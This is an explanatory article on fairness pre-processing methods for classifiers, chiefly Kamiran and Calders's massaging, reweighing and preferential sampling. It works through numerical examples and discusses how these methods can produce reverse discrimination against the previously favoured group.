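# Massaging and reweighing training data for fairness, and the reverse discrimination they can cause

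## Biased training data, and what reverse discrimination means

Massaging and reweighing change biased training data before a machine-learning model learns from it. Massaging changes the recorded outcomes of a few selected people, while reweighing keeps every record unchanged but makes some count more than others. Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, computer scientists then at Eindhoven University of Technology, proposed massaging in 2009, and proposed reweighing the same year with their colleague Mykola Pechenizkiy. Both methods aim to make a model give good outcomes, such as a job, a loan or a university place, to groups such as men and women at the same rate. Critics, including Kamiran and Calders themselves from 2011, have pointed out that equal rates can leave people in the previously more successful group worse off than comparable people in the other group. This is usually called reverse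 discrimination, although writers use the phrase for several different things.

### How a model picks up bias

These models are classifiers, which sort cases into classes, here only two. An algorithm builds a classifier from a table of past cases, the training data. Each row, or record, describes one person by the same set of attributes, such as sex, education and type of job. Another column, the label, records the outcome as + if it is the one the person wants (the favourable label) and − if it is the other. The algorithm looks for patterns that connect attributes to labels and returns a rule for labelling new people whose outcomes are still unknown.

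Most such rules compute a score, which estimates how likely the person is to belong in the + class, and compare it with a threshold. *Techniques for Discrimination-Free Predictive Models* (Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy, 2013) describes the common choice of 0.5. The decision boundary is where the score equals the threshold. Slightly different training data might have put a person who scores 0.52 on the other side of the boundary, while a person who scores 0.98 is far from it.

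The standard test of a classifier is accuracy, the share of held-back cases whose predicted label matches the recorded one. A classifier therefore scores higher when it agrees with past decisions, good or bad. If a firm turned down qualified women for years, a rule that also turns them down will match the firm's records better than one that does not.

St George's Hospital Medical School in London had this problem with a program fitted by hand to past practice. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, describes how a member of staff, Dr Franglen, studied the way admissions staff chose candidates for interview and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its gradings had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's. By 1982 it did all the initial screening. The application form did not ask about race, so the program used surname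 and place of birth instead. Women and applicants from racial minorities had a lower chance of an interview whatever their academic record, and as many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied one purely because of their sex or origin. The program copied the panel's bias without adding any of its own, and a learning algorithm does the same kind of copying automatically.

Prejudice of this sort probably does not affect everyone equally. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, model a biased decision-maker as someone who scores candidates on merit, then adds a fixed amount to men's scores and subtracts the same amount from women's. This changes the decision only for candidates near the threshold, not for very strong or very weak ones, which is why several of the methods concentrate on records near the threshold.

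Datasets can also go wrong in ways other than recording biased decisions. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2012) describes three scenarios. In the first, an employment bureau has years of records in which companies favoured white men for senior board posts. In the second, researchers survey patients in different hospitals with vague questions ("Is the patient anxious?"), and one interviewer says yes more readily than the rest, so the patients of one region look more anxious than they are. In the third, a bank cannot observe whether a borrower's family would help out after a job loss, which affects the risk of a mortgage. If family support correlates with ethnicity, using ethnicity as a stand-in makes the bank's predictions more accurate, but it is illegal.

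How much accuracy should matter depends on the scenario. The employment bureau's labels are partly wrong, so a model whose predictions differ from them may be an improvement, whereas the bank's labels are right, and ignoring ethnicity makes its predictions less accurate. Kamiran and Calders concede that insisting on accuracy is debatable when the labels come from a biased process. They keep it as a goal because any alternative would mean guessing which records have the wrong label.

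### Why deleting the column does not work

A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, ethnicity or age, on which decisions should not depend. Deleting it from the training data often does little to prevent discrimination, because other attributes can predict it. In a German dataset of loan applicants that Kamiran and colleagues discuss, credit rating correlates with age. Removing age does not remove the age discrimination, since home ownership, among other things, predicts age rather well. Kamiran and Calders call this the redlining effect, after the practice of drawing a red line on a map around districts where banks would not lend.

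*Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) gives a simple algebraic example. A biased clerk sets loan interest at y = β₀ − x₁ − z, where β₀ is a base rate, x₁ is the applicant's relative salary, and z encodes race, positive for White applicants and negative for others. White applicants therefore pay less interest than others with the same salary. The clerk does not use the applicant's zip code, x₂, but it has a correlation r with race. If salary and race are uncorrelated, a model trained on the clerk's decisions with z left out learns y = β₀ − x₁ − r·x₂. The term r·x₂ replaces the part of the race term that zip code can predict.

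When the data has many attributes, the stand-ins need not be strong. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, that a visit to one particular website is very weak evidence of a person's sex, but a whole browsing history can reveal it with fair accuracy.

### The discrimination score

To remove discrimination from a dataset one first needs a number for it. Kamiran and Calders illustrate theirs with ten invented job applicants:

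| Sex | Ethnicity | Highest degree | Job type | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | Native | High school | Board | + |
| M | Native | University | Board | + |
| M | Native | High school | Board | + |
| M | Non-native | High school | Healthcare | + |
| M | Non-native | University | Healthcare | − |
| F | Non-native | University | Education | − |
| F | Native | High school | Education | − |
| F | Native | None | Healthcare | + |
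| F | Non-native | University | Education | − |
| F | Native | High school | Board | + |

The group with the higher rate of favourable labels is the favoured group, and the other is the deprived group. The discrimination score is the difference between their rates:

disc = P(+ | favoured) − P(+ | deprived)

Four of the five men and two of the five women got the job, so the score is 4/5 − 2/5, or 40 percentage points. With ethnicity as the sensitive attribute, the same table gives 5/6 − 1/4, or about 58 points. The formula also applies to a classifier's predictions, with predicted labels in place of recorded ones.

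Kamiran and Calders prefer a difference to a ratio because it is the numerator of the usual statistical test for comparing two proportions, and because it is easy to interpret. They grant that one could defend a ratio or a measure from information theory on similar grounds. The score depends only on group and outcome, and doesn't account for education or job type.

*Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2023) gives the standard formulas for three other common measures. Demographic parity means that both groups receive favourable predictions at the same rate, so the discrimination score of the predictions is zero. The false negative rate is the share of people with true label + whom the model marks −. Equalized odds means that the groups have the same false negative rate and the same false positive rate, which is the share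 of people with true label − whom the model marks +.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan prove that when the share of true + labels differs between groups and there are two possible outcomes, no classifier can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds unless its predictions are independent of the outcome. Among the ten applicants, a classifier that reproduced every label would make no errors and satisfy equalized odds, but it would have a score of 40 points. To reach parity while still accepting six people, it has to reject one man labelled + and accept one woman labelled −. Each group then has three acceptances out of five, but the false negative rate is 25% for men and zero for women. Rejecting that man is an error only if he deserved his +, which the table doesn't show.

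### Three places to intervene

Massaging and reweighing are pre-processing methods, which alter the training data and leave the learning algorithm unchanged. In-processing methods change the algorithm, for example by accounting for discrimination while building a decision tree. Post-processing methods adjust the finished model or its outputs, for example by setting a separate threshold for each group. The survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort et al., 2022) covered 341 publications, of which 123 used pre-processing, 212 in-processing and 56 post-processing, with some using more than one. Any learning algorithm can use pre-processed data, but pre-processing gives less control over the resulting model. If a transformation made the attributes independent of group, every model trained on them would satisfy demographic parity, but massaging and reweighing only remove the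 association between group and label. The attributes still contain information about group membership, so Kamiran and Calders say only that a model trained on such data is likely to discriminate less.

### Four things called reverse discrimination

In its simplest sense, reverse discrimination means that the discrimination score has dropped below zero, so the formerly deprived group now gets the favourable label more often. Rounding alone can cause this. In the course text *Pre-processing Algorithms*, Weerts massages a ten-person table in which 5 of 6 citizens and 1 of 4 non-citizens have the favourable label. Equal rates would require changing 1.4 labels in each group. Rounding up to two leaves citizens at 3/6 and non-citizens at 3/4, a score of −25 points, while rounding down to one would have left a score of +17. Zhang and Weiss (2023) may mean something similar when they warn in *Fair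 Decision-making Under Uncertainty* that massaging can leave formerly favoured communities discriminated against, but they don't specify a measure.

A negative score does not by itself show reverse discrimination, however, because many recent works subtract in the other order. The benchmark *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) lists a "statistical parity" of −0.195 for Adult, a widely used set of US census records, and 0.000 after reweighing. Here the negative value means that women are at a disadvantage in the original data.

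Žliobaitė and colleagues mean something else: worse treatment of the favoured group than of comparable people in the deprived group. In the Adult data men work 42.4 hours a week on average and women 36.4. A model that assigned both the same average income would be paying men less than women for the same hours. Here the discrimination score is no help, because it can be exactly zero while every man faces worse odds than a woman in the same position. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply to a university with two programmes:

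| | Medicine | Computer science | Both programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women accepted | 200 of 800 (25%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |
| Men accepted | 20 of 200 (10%) | 280 of 800 (35%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |

The overall rates are equal, so the score is 30% − 30% = 0. But within each programme, a man's chance is 15 percentage points lower than a woman's. The totals match only because most men applied to the programme that is easier to get into.

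This reading depends on who counts as comparable. If choice of programme is a legitimate reason for different outcomes, the men have a complaint. But if the university steered women towards medicine to keep their numbers down, comparing applicants within each programme hides part of the problem. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan make the same point about employers who demand more education than a job needs, knowing that one group has less of it. Žliobaitė and colleagues leave it to the law or experts in the field to decide which reasons are legitimate, then split the score into the part those reasons explain and the part they don't.

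Reverse discrimination can also refer to procedure. Kamiran and Calders use the term for a classifier that offsets bias by using a person's group when it makes a decision, for example by requiring a score of 0.4 from women and 0.6 from men. A woman and a man who both score 0.5 then get different decisions because of their sex. They object that a decision-maker may have to defend this in court, and that it is contradictory to use the sensitive attribute to make decisions independent of it. Their own methods use group membership only during training. This rules out separate thresholds, but a model trained on altered data may still treat members of the favoured group worse than comparable people in the other group.

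The last usage concerns errors. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) simulated datasets with accurate labels and found that reweighing raised the false negative rate of the group with more positive cases, which they describe as an unintended harm. This resembles the university example, with the true label determining who is comparable. Among people who should have received a +, members of one group fail to receive one more often than before. The argument depends on the labels being accurate, so it is much stronger for a confirmed diagnosis than for a hiring manager's old decisions.

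From here on, reverse discrimination without further qualification means worse treatment of the favoured group than of comparable people in the deprived group.

Weerts's version of massaging first computes each group's rate of favourable labels and treats the group with the higher rate as favoured, whatever its position in society. In car insurance that would be women, because men have more accidents. Insurers charged men more until the European Court of Justice ruled in March 2011 that prices could no longer differ by sex. In medicine, where + may mean that a patient has a condition and gets flagged for care, the favoured group can be the sicker one. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression among ethnic minorities. If a minority has more cases and clinics record them accurately, it is the favoured group, and reweighing will make the model miss more of its cases. If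 clinics screen its members less often, it may have fewer recorded cases and count as deprived, and reweighing may then correct some of the undercount.

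## Massaging: changing labels near the decision boundary (2009)

Kamiran and Calders (2009) introduced massaging in a conference paper, *Classifying without discriminating*. They aimed to make the "least intrusive modifications" that would leave a dataset unbiased, then train an ordinary classifier on it. They tested the method on credit approval data.

Massaging keeps all the columns in the training data and changes some of the labels. The obvious alternative was to delete the sensitive attribute and the attributes that correlate with it most, which Kamiran and Calders call suppression and use as the baseline for their own methods. Each deletion removes useful information. Home ownership in the German loan data, for instance, may help predict whether a person will repay.

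### The algorithm

The method has five steps:

1. Train a preliminary model, the ranker, on the original data, and use it to score how likely each record is to have the favourable label.
2. List the members of the deprived group who have the label −, from the highest score down. These are the promotion candidates.
3. List the members of the favoured group who have the label +, from the lowest score up. These are the demotion candidates.
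4. Change the first M promotion candidates to + and the first M demotion candidates to −.
5. Train the final model on the changed data.

The ranker is an ordinary classifier trained on biased data, so it probably discriminates too. Kamiran and colleagues accept this and would not use it to make decisions, but it still shows which members of each group came closest to a different outcome. Ranking each group separately also helps. Naive Bayes, which Kamiran and Calders used as a ranker in 2009, treats each attribute as an independent piece of evidence and multiplies the pieces together. Being a woman therefore lowers every woman's odds by the same factor, which leaves the order among the women unchanged.

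Any model that produces scores can be used as the ranker. In 2009 the ranker and the final model were both naive Bayes, while the 2012 version allows any combination. One of the rankers in the later tests scores a person by the labels of the seven most similar records. The software library described in *Themis-ml* (Bantilan, 2017) lets users choose the ranker. Another library, described in scikit-fair's *Preprocessing* guide, uses logistic regression, which computes a score from a weighted sum of the attributes. The choice of ranker affects whose labels change, but not how many labels change.

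### How many labels to change

Let d and f be the sizes of the deprived and favoured groups, d₊ and f₊ the numbers of favourable labels in each, and N the number of all records. The discrimination score, disc, is f₊/f − d₊/d. After M changes in each group it becomes:

(f₊ − M)/f − (d₊ + M)/d = disc − M × (1/f + 1/d) = disc − M × N/(d × f)

This is zero when:

M = disc × d × f / N

M is also the number of extra favourable labels that the deprived group needs to reach the overall rate. The favoured group loses the same number, so the total stays at (f₊ − M) + (d₊ + M) = f₊ + d₊. Kamiran and Calders want a fixed total because favourable outcomes, such as bank loans and university places, are often scarce.

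For the ten job applicants of the previous section, the score is 40 points and there are five people of each sex, so M = 0.4 × 5 × 5/10 = 1. The ranker's scores put the candidates in this order:

| Candidates | Ethnicity | Highest degree | Job type | Ranker's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women to promote | Native | High school | Education | 40% |
| | Non-native | University | Education | 2% |
| | Non-native | University | Education | 2% |
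| Men to demote | Non-native | High school | Healthcare | 69% |
| | Native | University | Board | 89% |
| | Native | High school | Board | 98% |
| | Native | High school | Board | 98% |

The woman with a score of 40% changes from − to +, and the man with a score of 69% changes from + to −. Three of the five men and three of the five women now have a favourable label.

The census income data has 48,842 records, covering 16,192 women and 32,650 men. The favourable label means an income above $50,000 a year, and the share of men who have it is 19.45 percentage points higher than the share of women. So M = 0.1945 × 16,192 × 32,650 / 48,842, which is about 2,105.3, or 2,106 after rounding up. Massaging would relabel 13% of the women and 6% of the men, 4,212 people in all.

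Promoting women without demoting any men would equalize the rates with fewer label changes, about 3,150, but it would also add that many high earners to the data. Kamiran and Calders prove that no method that keeps the number of high earners fixed needs fewer changes than massaging.

### Why borderline records

Massaging changes labels near the decision boundary partly to preserve accuracy. A middling score means that either label is plausible, so changing the label disturbs the overall pattern less than giving a + to somebody with a score of 2%. In Kamiran and Calders's tests, the loss of accuracy was modest.

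The choice also rests on a claim by Kamiran and Calders that records near the decision boundary are more likely to owe their label to discrimination. This follows if bias works like the fixed penalty in the model by Žliobaitė and colleagues. The women rejected unfairly then have more merit than all the other rejected women, so a ranker that orders the rejected women by merit will put them first.

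"Near the boundary" describes the algorithm only loosely. It starts with the highest-scoring rejected woman, so one with a score of 95% comes before one with a score of 50%. In another version of the ten-person table, about bank customers with high and low incomes, Kamiran and colleagues change the label of a woman with a score of 66%. The ranker would already have given her a +.

Because of this ordering, massaging can promote qualified women even when the bias has nothing to do with borderline cases. Suppose an employer has 100 male and 100 female applicants, with 50 qualified people in each group. The employer hires all 50 qualified men, but throws away some of the women's applications unread and hires only 26 of the qualified women. The discrimination score is 24 points, so M = 0.24 × 100 × 100/200 = 12. A perfect ranker puts the 24 qualified women who were rejected at the top of the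 list, so all 12 promotions go to them.

The problem with the demotions is that twelve qualified men lose a favourable label they got fairly. The data had 24 wrong labels before massaging and has 24 afterwards, half of which now belong to men. If there were only 76 jobs, this is a reasonable outcome, since equal treatment of 100 qualified people would have given about 38 jobs to each sex. If the employer would have hired everyone who was qualified, massaging has corrected half of the injustice to women and added a new injustice to men.

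Massaging assumes that the ranker's scores reflect merit, which is doubtful when bias has pushed some people far from the boundary. Among the ten applicants, the two women with scores of 2% are non-native and have university degrees. The woman who gets the + is native, has a high-school diploma and applied for the same type of job. If past decisions were also biased against non-native applicants, the ranker has learned that bias and puts the two women last because of it. The more consistently the data disadvantages a subgroup, the less likely massaging is to help its members.

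The man who loses his + is the only non-native applicant who had one. After massaging, men and women have favourable labels at the same rate, but all six native applicants have a favourable label and none of the four non-native applicants do. The gap between the ethnic groups has grown from 58 percentage points to 100. An example with ten invented people can't show how often this happens in real data, but Kamiran and colleagues warn that removing discrimination by sex may similarly introduce discrimination by age.

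Kamiran and Calders's experiments could not show whether massaging had found the people who were treated unfairly. They measured accuracy against the original labels, which are the same for a woman the employer wrongly rejected and for one who was unsuitable. The Alan Turing Institute points out in its notes on relabelling that telling the two apart requires the true outcomes or expert knowledge of the cases. Anyone who had either for every record could correct the labels directly, without a ranker.

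### How the method can overshoot

Massaging can overshoot and push its own discrimination score below zero. One cause is rounding, as in Weerts's table of citizens and non-citizens. Kamiran and Calders always round M up, and each pair of changes moves the score by N/(d × f), so they can overshoot by almost that much. One pair moves the score by 40 points in the table of ten applicants, but by less than a hundredth of a point in the census data. Rounding therefore matters only when a group is very small. With five people in one group and 10,000 in the other, one pair would still move the score by 20 points.

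The final model can overshoot by much more, because equal rates in the training data don't guarantee equal rates in the predictions. A few new labels can change the model's prediction for everyone with similar attributes. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for four jobs, each of which attracts only one sex. The score is 20 points, so M is 10. The ranker scores people by how often applicants for the same job succeeded, so all ten promotions go to would-be teachers and all ten demotions to would-be drivers. The final model looks only at the job, and accepts every applicant for a job if more than half of that job's training records have the label +.

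| Job | Applicants | + labels before | + labels after | Model before | Model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 60 women | 23 | 33 | Rejects all | Accepts all |
| Cook | 40 women | 7 | 7 | Rejects all | Rejects all |
| Engineer | 30 men | 24 | 24 | Accepts all | Accepts all |
| Driver | 70 men | 26 | 16 | Rejects all | Rejects all |

Massaging equalises the labels at 40 out of 100 for each sex, but it does not equalise the predictions. A model trained on the original data accepts 30% of men and no women, while one trained on the massaged data accepts 30% of men and 60% of women. The ten new labels among the teachers have changed 60 predictions and moved the score of the predictions from +30 points to −30.

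Real attributes rarely separate the sexes so neatly, and the error can also be in the opposite direction. Kamiran and Calders found that massaging has more effect on models that are sensitive to small changes in the data, such as decision trees, than on less sensitive ones, such as naive Bayes. A user can measure the score on held-back data afterwards, but the algorithm doesn't use the result to adjust M.

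### The objection that massaging falsifies records

Massaging gives some training examples outcomes that never happened. Bantilan calls it intrusive for this reason, and adds that it defines fairness narrowly, as an even distribution of benefits between two groups. The Alan Turing Institute warns that the new labels may create patterns that don't reflect real relationships in the data.

Kamiran and Calders call their own method "rather intrusive". They defend it by saying that they change as few labels as they can and choose the ones that discrimination is most likely to have affected. They contrast this with Domingos's older MetaCost method, which relabels the whole training set to account for some errors being worse than others. They also alter only the training data and test every model on untouched records. They offer reweighing as an alternative for people who still object to changing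 labels.

This defence works better for labels that record judgements than for labels that record facts. If a hiring decision was biased, changing its label may make the data more accurate. But the census label records whether somebody earned more than $50,000, and massaging gives the high-income label to 2,106 women who did not earn that much. One could reply that some of them would have earned more in a fairer labour market, but the label would then record what a person ought to have earned, and a ranker trained on actual incomes is weak evidence of that.

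### Relabelling until similar people get the same label (2011)

In 2011, Luong, Ruggieri and Turini, then at the University of Pisa, proposed a different way of choosing which labels to change. They started from situation testing, which has a basis in discrimination law. *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024) explains that situation testing compares pairs of similar people who differ only in the sensitive attribute.

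Records of past decisions rarely contain such perfect pairs, so Luong and colleagues use nearest neighbours. For each person, they find the k most similar people in the deprived group and the k most similar in the favoured group. If the two sets of neighbours fared very differently, they count the person as a victim of discrimination and change the label. Suppose 8 of the 10 men most similar to a rejected woman got the job, but only 2 of the 10 most similar women did. The gap is 60 percentage points, so her label would change to +. If 2 out of 10 had succeeded in both sets, her label would stay the same.

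Kamiran and Calders say that the method of Luong and colleagues is very close to massaging, especially when massaging uses a nearest-neighbour ranker. The main difference is when relabelling stops. Massaging stops after M pairs, when the overall rates are equal, even if some women are still worse off than similar men. Reaching M may also require relabelling women whom nobody treated unfairly. Luong and colleagues continue until all the labels are consistent, however many changes that takes. In the university example, where 30% of each sex got in but men did worse within both programmes, M is zero, so massaging would do nothing. Comparing men and women who applied to the same programme would reveal the difference.

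Kamiran and Calders think the data cleaned by Luong and colleagues is probably preferable from a legal point of view, because it contains fewer "illegal inconsistencies". They are less sure that a classifier trained on it would be free of discrimination as they define it. Their doubt is fair, because if men and women apply for different jobs or have different qualifications, similar people can have consistent labels while the overall rates for the two groups remain far apart.

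The neighbour method also needs a distance function to define how similar two people are. If the distance ignores education, it will match people with very different qualifications. If it weights zip code heavily, living in another district will count as a good reason for a different outcome, which brings back redlining. *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* describes the need for such a function as a drawback of all definitions that compare individuals, and reports that Lenders and Calders later developed an algorithm to learn the weights from data. In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Alvarez and Ruggieri extend the approach with a causal model and ask what the outcome would have been if the person had belonged to the other group.

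Kamiran and Calders suggested combining the two ideas by giving more weight in the distance measure to attributes that are legitimate grounds for a decision, such as past accidents when a driver applies for insurance. Žliobaitė and colleagues had meanwhile found a simpler way to account for legitimate grounds, by applying massaging separately within groups of comparable people.

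## Reweighing and resampling: changing how much each record counts (2009–2010)

The complaint that massaging falsifies records is about changed labels, so an obvious remedy is to change something else. Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy (2009), in *Building classifiers with independency constraints*, looked for accurate models whose predictions are independent of a given attribute, such as sex. One of their solutions was reweighing, which gives each record a weight. A record with a weight of 2 counts as two records during training, and one with a weight of 0.5 counts as half a record. Reweighing leaves every label unchanged. It also needs no ranker, so it doesn't rely on scores from a model trained on biased data.

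### The weights

Reweighing sorts the training records into four cells, one for each combination of group and label. If group and label were independent, a cell's share of the records would be the group's share multiplied by the label's share. Half of the ten job applicants are women and 60% of the ten got the job, so accepted women should make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the table. They make up only 20%. The weight is the expected share divided by the actual one:

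weight = (group's share × label's share) / cell's share

For an accepted woman this is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. The same calculation gives the other weights:

| Cell | Records | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted women | 2 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 3 |
| Rejected women | 3 | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | 2 |
| Accepted men | 4 | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 3 |
| Rejected men | 1 | 20% | 10% | 2 | 2 |

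In the weighted data, three out of five women and three out of five men have the favourable label.

Reweighing always brings the discrimination score to 0, which can be proved as follows. Let N be the number of records, p the overall share of + labels, g the size of a group, and c the number of its members with the label +. Each of those members gets the weight (g/N × p)/(c/N) = gp/c, so together they weigh c × gp/c = gp. By the same reasoning, the group's members with the label − weigh g(1 − p). The whole group therefore weighs gp + g(1 − p) = g, its original size, and its weighted rate of favourable labels is gp/g = p. Both groups have this rate, so the discrimination score is p − p = 0, and the overall rate of favourable labels is still p.

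A quicker way to calculate gp/c, the weight of a + record, is to divide the overall rate of + records by the group's own rate. In the census data, about 24% of people have a high income, and the rate is about 11% for women and 30% for men. A high-earning woman therefore gets a weight of about 2.2 and a high-earning man 0.8. Massaging would label 2,106 more women as high earners, whereas reweighing more than doubles the weight of each woman who actually has a high income.

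### How small cells gain influence

The only rejected man among the ten applicants now counts double. He is non-native, has a university degree and applied for a healthcare job. The one other non-native man who applied for a healthcare job was successful, so their success rate was 50% in the original data. In the weighted data it is 0.75/(0.75 + 2), or 27%, so a model trained on it will predict a lower chance of success for non-native men. If the employer rejected this man because of his ethnicity, reweighing by sex has doubled the influence of a discriminatory decision. Across the whole table, the gap in success rates between native and non-native applicants grows from 58 percentage points to 70, which is still less than the 100 points that massaging produced.

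A cell's total weight depends on the size of the group and the overall rate of each label, however few records the cell contains. Suppose an employer accepts 990 out of 1,000 men and 510 out of 1,000 women. The overall rejection rate is 25%, so the ten rejected men must count as 250, and each gets a weight of 25. If a clerk recorded one of those rejections by mistake, that record counts as much as 25 unweighted ones.

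Reweighing fails if any combination of group and outcome has no records. Suppose somebody wanted to equalize acceptance rates for all four combinations of sex and ethnicity among the ten applicants. The table has no rejected native men and no accepted non-native women, so the formula would divide by zero. Reweighing also couldn't give the model an accepted non-native woman to learn from, whereas massaging could relabel a rejected one as accepted.

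### How an algorithm uses the weights

Many learning algorithms look for the model with the smallest total loss, where each record's loss is a penalty that grows as its prediction gets worse. If records have weights, the algorithm multiplies each record's loss by its weight before adding the losses up. According to the guide to the *weights column* in H2O, a machine-learning platform, giving a row a weight of 2 is identical to duplicating it. Algorithms that count records, such as naive Bayes and decision trees, add up their weights instead.

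Kamiran and Calders describe reweighing as a form of cost-sensitive learning, in which some errors count more than others. For example, a spam filter does more harm by hiding a genuine email than by letting spam through. Among the ten applicants, rejecting a woman who was accepted in the training data counts as 1.5 errors, and accepting a woman who was rejected counts as 0.67.

If the model can tell the sexes apart, these weights amount to a different threshold for each sex. Suppose women with certain qualifications had a probability q of being accepted in the past. Rejecting all of them gives an average weighted error of 1.5q per woman, and accepting all of them gives 0.67(1 − q). Accepting them gives the smaller error when q is above 0.67/(1.5 + 0.67), or 31%. For men the threshold is 2/(0.75 + 2), or 73%. Kamiran and Calders don't let the final model use sex when it makes decisions, but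 other attributes may reveal it. The better they reveal it, the closer the model comes to using these two thresholds.

Whether that is unfair to men depends on why women had lower chances in the past. If bias was the only reason, a woman with a 31% chance may be as well qualified as a man with a 73% chance, and the two thresholds cancel the bias. If part of the difference had a legitimate reason, the thresholds overcorrect. If the old labels were accurate, the higher threshold makes the model miss more of the men who deserve a +. Ionescu and colleagues measured this effect on errors in simulated data.

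### When weights have little or no effect

Some software does not accept weights. The widely used Python library scikit-learn added them to its neural networks only in version 1.7, released in June 2025. Weights also make no difference to some algorithms, such as a nearest-neighbour classifier that copies the label of the single most similar record, because it has only one vote to count.

Weighting training records may have little effect on large neural networks in the end. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained several kinds of networks on several datasets. The weights affected predictions early in training, but the effect faded with further training if the network could fit all the training labels. This makes sense, because once the network predicts every label correctly, each loss is close to zero, so giving a record a weight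 of 2 changes little.

Byrd and Lipton found that two common techniques restored part of the weights' effect: L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, and batch normalization, which rescales values inside the network. They considered this remedy awkward because it is unclear why anyone should have to adjust the regularization to make the weights work properly. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) lists an alternative, importance tempering, which Lu and colleagues designed for such networks in 2022.

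The problem is probably smaller for the tables of personal records that fairness researchers usually study, because two people with the same attributes often have different outcomes, and no model can fit both labels. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) tested a simple linear model on classes that a line could separate perfectly and on classes that overlapped. With separable classes, the model ended up with the same decision boundary whatever the weights. With overlapping classes, it assigned more test cases to the more heavily weighted class, even at the end of training. A large network might still memorize a table with so many attributes that no two records match.

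### Uniform sampling

For algorithms that can't use weights, Kamiran and Calders proposed resampling, which builds a new training set in which some records appear several times and others are missing. The simplest version, which Kamiran and colleagues describe, draws records at random from the whole dataset with a probability proportional to their weight. A record with a weight of 2.4 is four times as likely to be picked in each draw as one with a weight of 0.6. Because the draws are random, the cells reach their intended sizes only on average.

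Uniform sampling gets the sizes right by treating each cell separately. Kamiran and Calders illustrate it with 40 records, 20 from each group. The deprived group has 8 favourable labels and the favoured group has 12, so the discrimination score is 12/20 − 8/20, or 20 points. The method has three steps:

1. Calculate each cell's target size, which is the size of the group times the number of records with that label, divided by the number of all records. Here it is 20 × 20/40 = 10 for every cell.
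2. Draw that many records at random from each cell, putting each one back after drawing it.
3. Combine the four samples and train the model on them.

Resampling turns the cells of 8, 12, 12 and 8 records into four cells of 10, and the score falls to zero. Each record goes back after it is drawn, so some can be picked repeatedly and others never. Even in a cell that grows from eight records to ten, about two of the original records will be missing on average. A different random draw also gives a different training set, and perhaps a different model.

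### Preferential sampling

In 2010 Kamiran and Calders introduced preferential sampling, which has the same target sizes but uses a ranker to choose the records. As with massaging, they assumed that discrimination is most likely to have affected people near the decision boundary. The steps are:

1. Train a ranker on the original data and score every record.
2. Sort each cell so that the records nearest the boundary come first. Among records labelled + these are the ones with the lowest scores, and among records labelled − the ones with the highest.
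3. In a cell that is too large, delete records from the top of the list until it reaches its target size.
4. In a cell that is too small, duplicate the record at the top, move it and its copy to the bottom, and repeat until the cell reaches its target size.
5. Train the final model on the result.

In the example with 40 records this means four deletions and four duplications:

| Cell | Before | After | Change |
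|---|---|---|---|
| Deprived group, + | 8 | 10 | Duplicate the two lowest-scoring records |
| Deprived group, − | 12 | 10 | Delete the two highest-scoring records |
| Favoured group, + | 12 | 10 | Delete the two lowest-scoring records |
| Favoured group, − | 8 | 10 | Duplicate the two highest-scoring records |

Moving each duplicated record to the bottom spreads the copies evenly. In the census data, the cell of high-earning women must grow to about 2.2 times its size, so every woman in it would appear twice before any appeared a third time.

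Among the ten job applicants, preferential sampling deletes the rejected woman with a score of 40% and the accepted man with a score of 69%. Massaging changes the labels of the same two people. Apart from rounding, the two methods always select the same records when they use the same ranker, because both take the same number from the top of the same two lists. Preferential sampling then replaces the deleted records with copies of an accepted woman and the rejected man. The ethnic gap rises to 100 points, as it did after massaging.

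The Alan Turing Institute's *Preferential Sampling* page warns that a model may overfit to the duplicates, learning the peculiarities of a few people instead of a general pattern. Deletion can also remove useful examples. Both risks are greatest near the boundary, where the method makes all its changes and good training data matters most.

### The same target as massaging

Massaging, reweighing and both kinds of sampling give the ten applicants the same totals: three accepted women, two rejected women, three accepted men and two rejected men. Massaging and preferential sampling select particular individuals, while reweighing changes how much every record in a cell counts, including the records of people whom discrimination never affected.

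The difference matters when some of the labels are wrong. The employer in the previous section wrongly rejected 24 qualified women. Even with a perfect ranker, massaging left 24 wrong labels, half of them now on men's records. Reweighing gives each rejected woman a weight of 0.84, which reduces the influence of the wrong labels to that of about 20 records. Preferential sampling with a perfect ranker deletes the records of 12 wrongly rejected women and creates no new errors, leaving 12 wrong labels. A poor ranker would worsen that result but would not affect reweighing.

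If bias works like the fixed penalty in the model by Žliobaitė and colleagues, reweighing has the further advantage of giving more weight to the most trustworthy labels. These belong to accepted women, who had enough merit to succeed despite the penalty, and rejected men, who failed despite a bonus. Bias against women can't explain either outcome. The argument fails if the decision-maker had other prejudices as well, which may have affected the rejected non-native man.

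Žliobaitė and colleagues found that preferential sampling, like massaging, caused reverse discrimination against the favoured group when they applied it to a whole dataset, because it also removes differences that have a legitimate explanation. Reweighing carries the same risk because it also equalizes the groups' rates of positive outcomes.

The discrimination score of the final predictions can also end up above or below zero. In the earlier example of 200 applicants for four jobs, each of which attracts only one sex, the overall rate of favourable labels is 40%, against 30% for women and 50% for men. The weights are therefore 1.33 for accepted women, 0.86 for rejected women, 0.8 for accepted men and 1.2 for rejected men. The model follows the same majority rule as before, but now measures the majority by weight.

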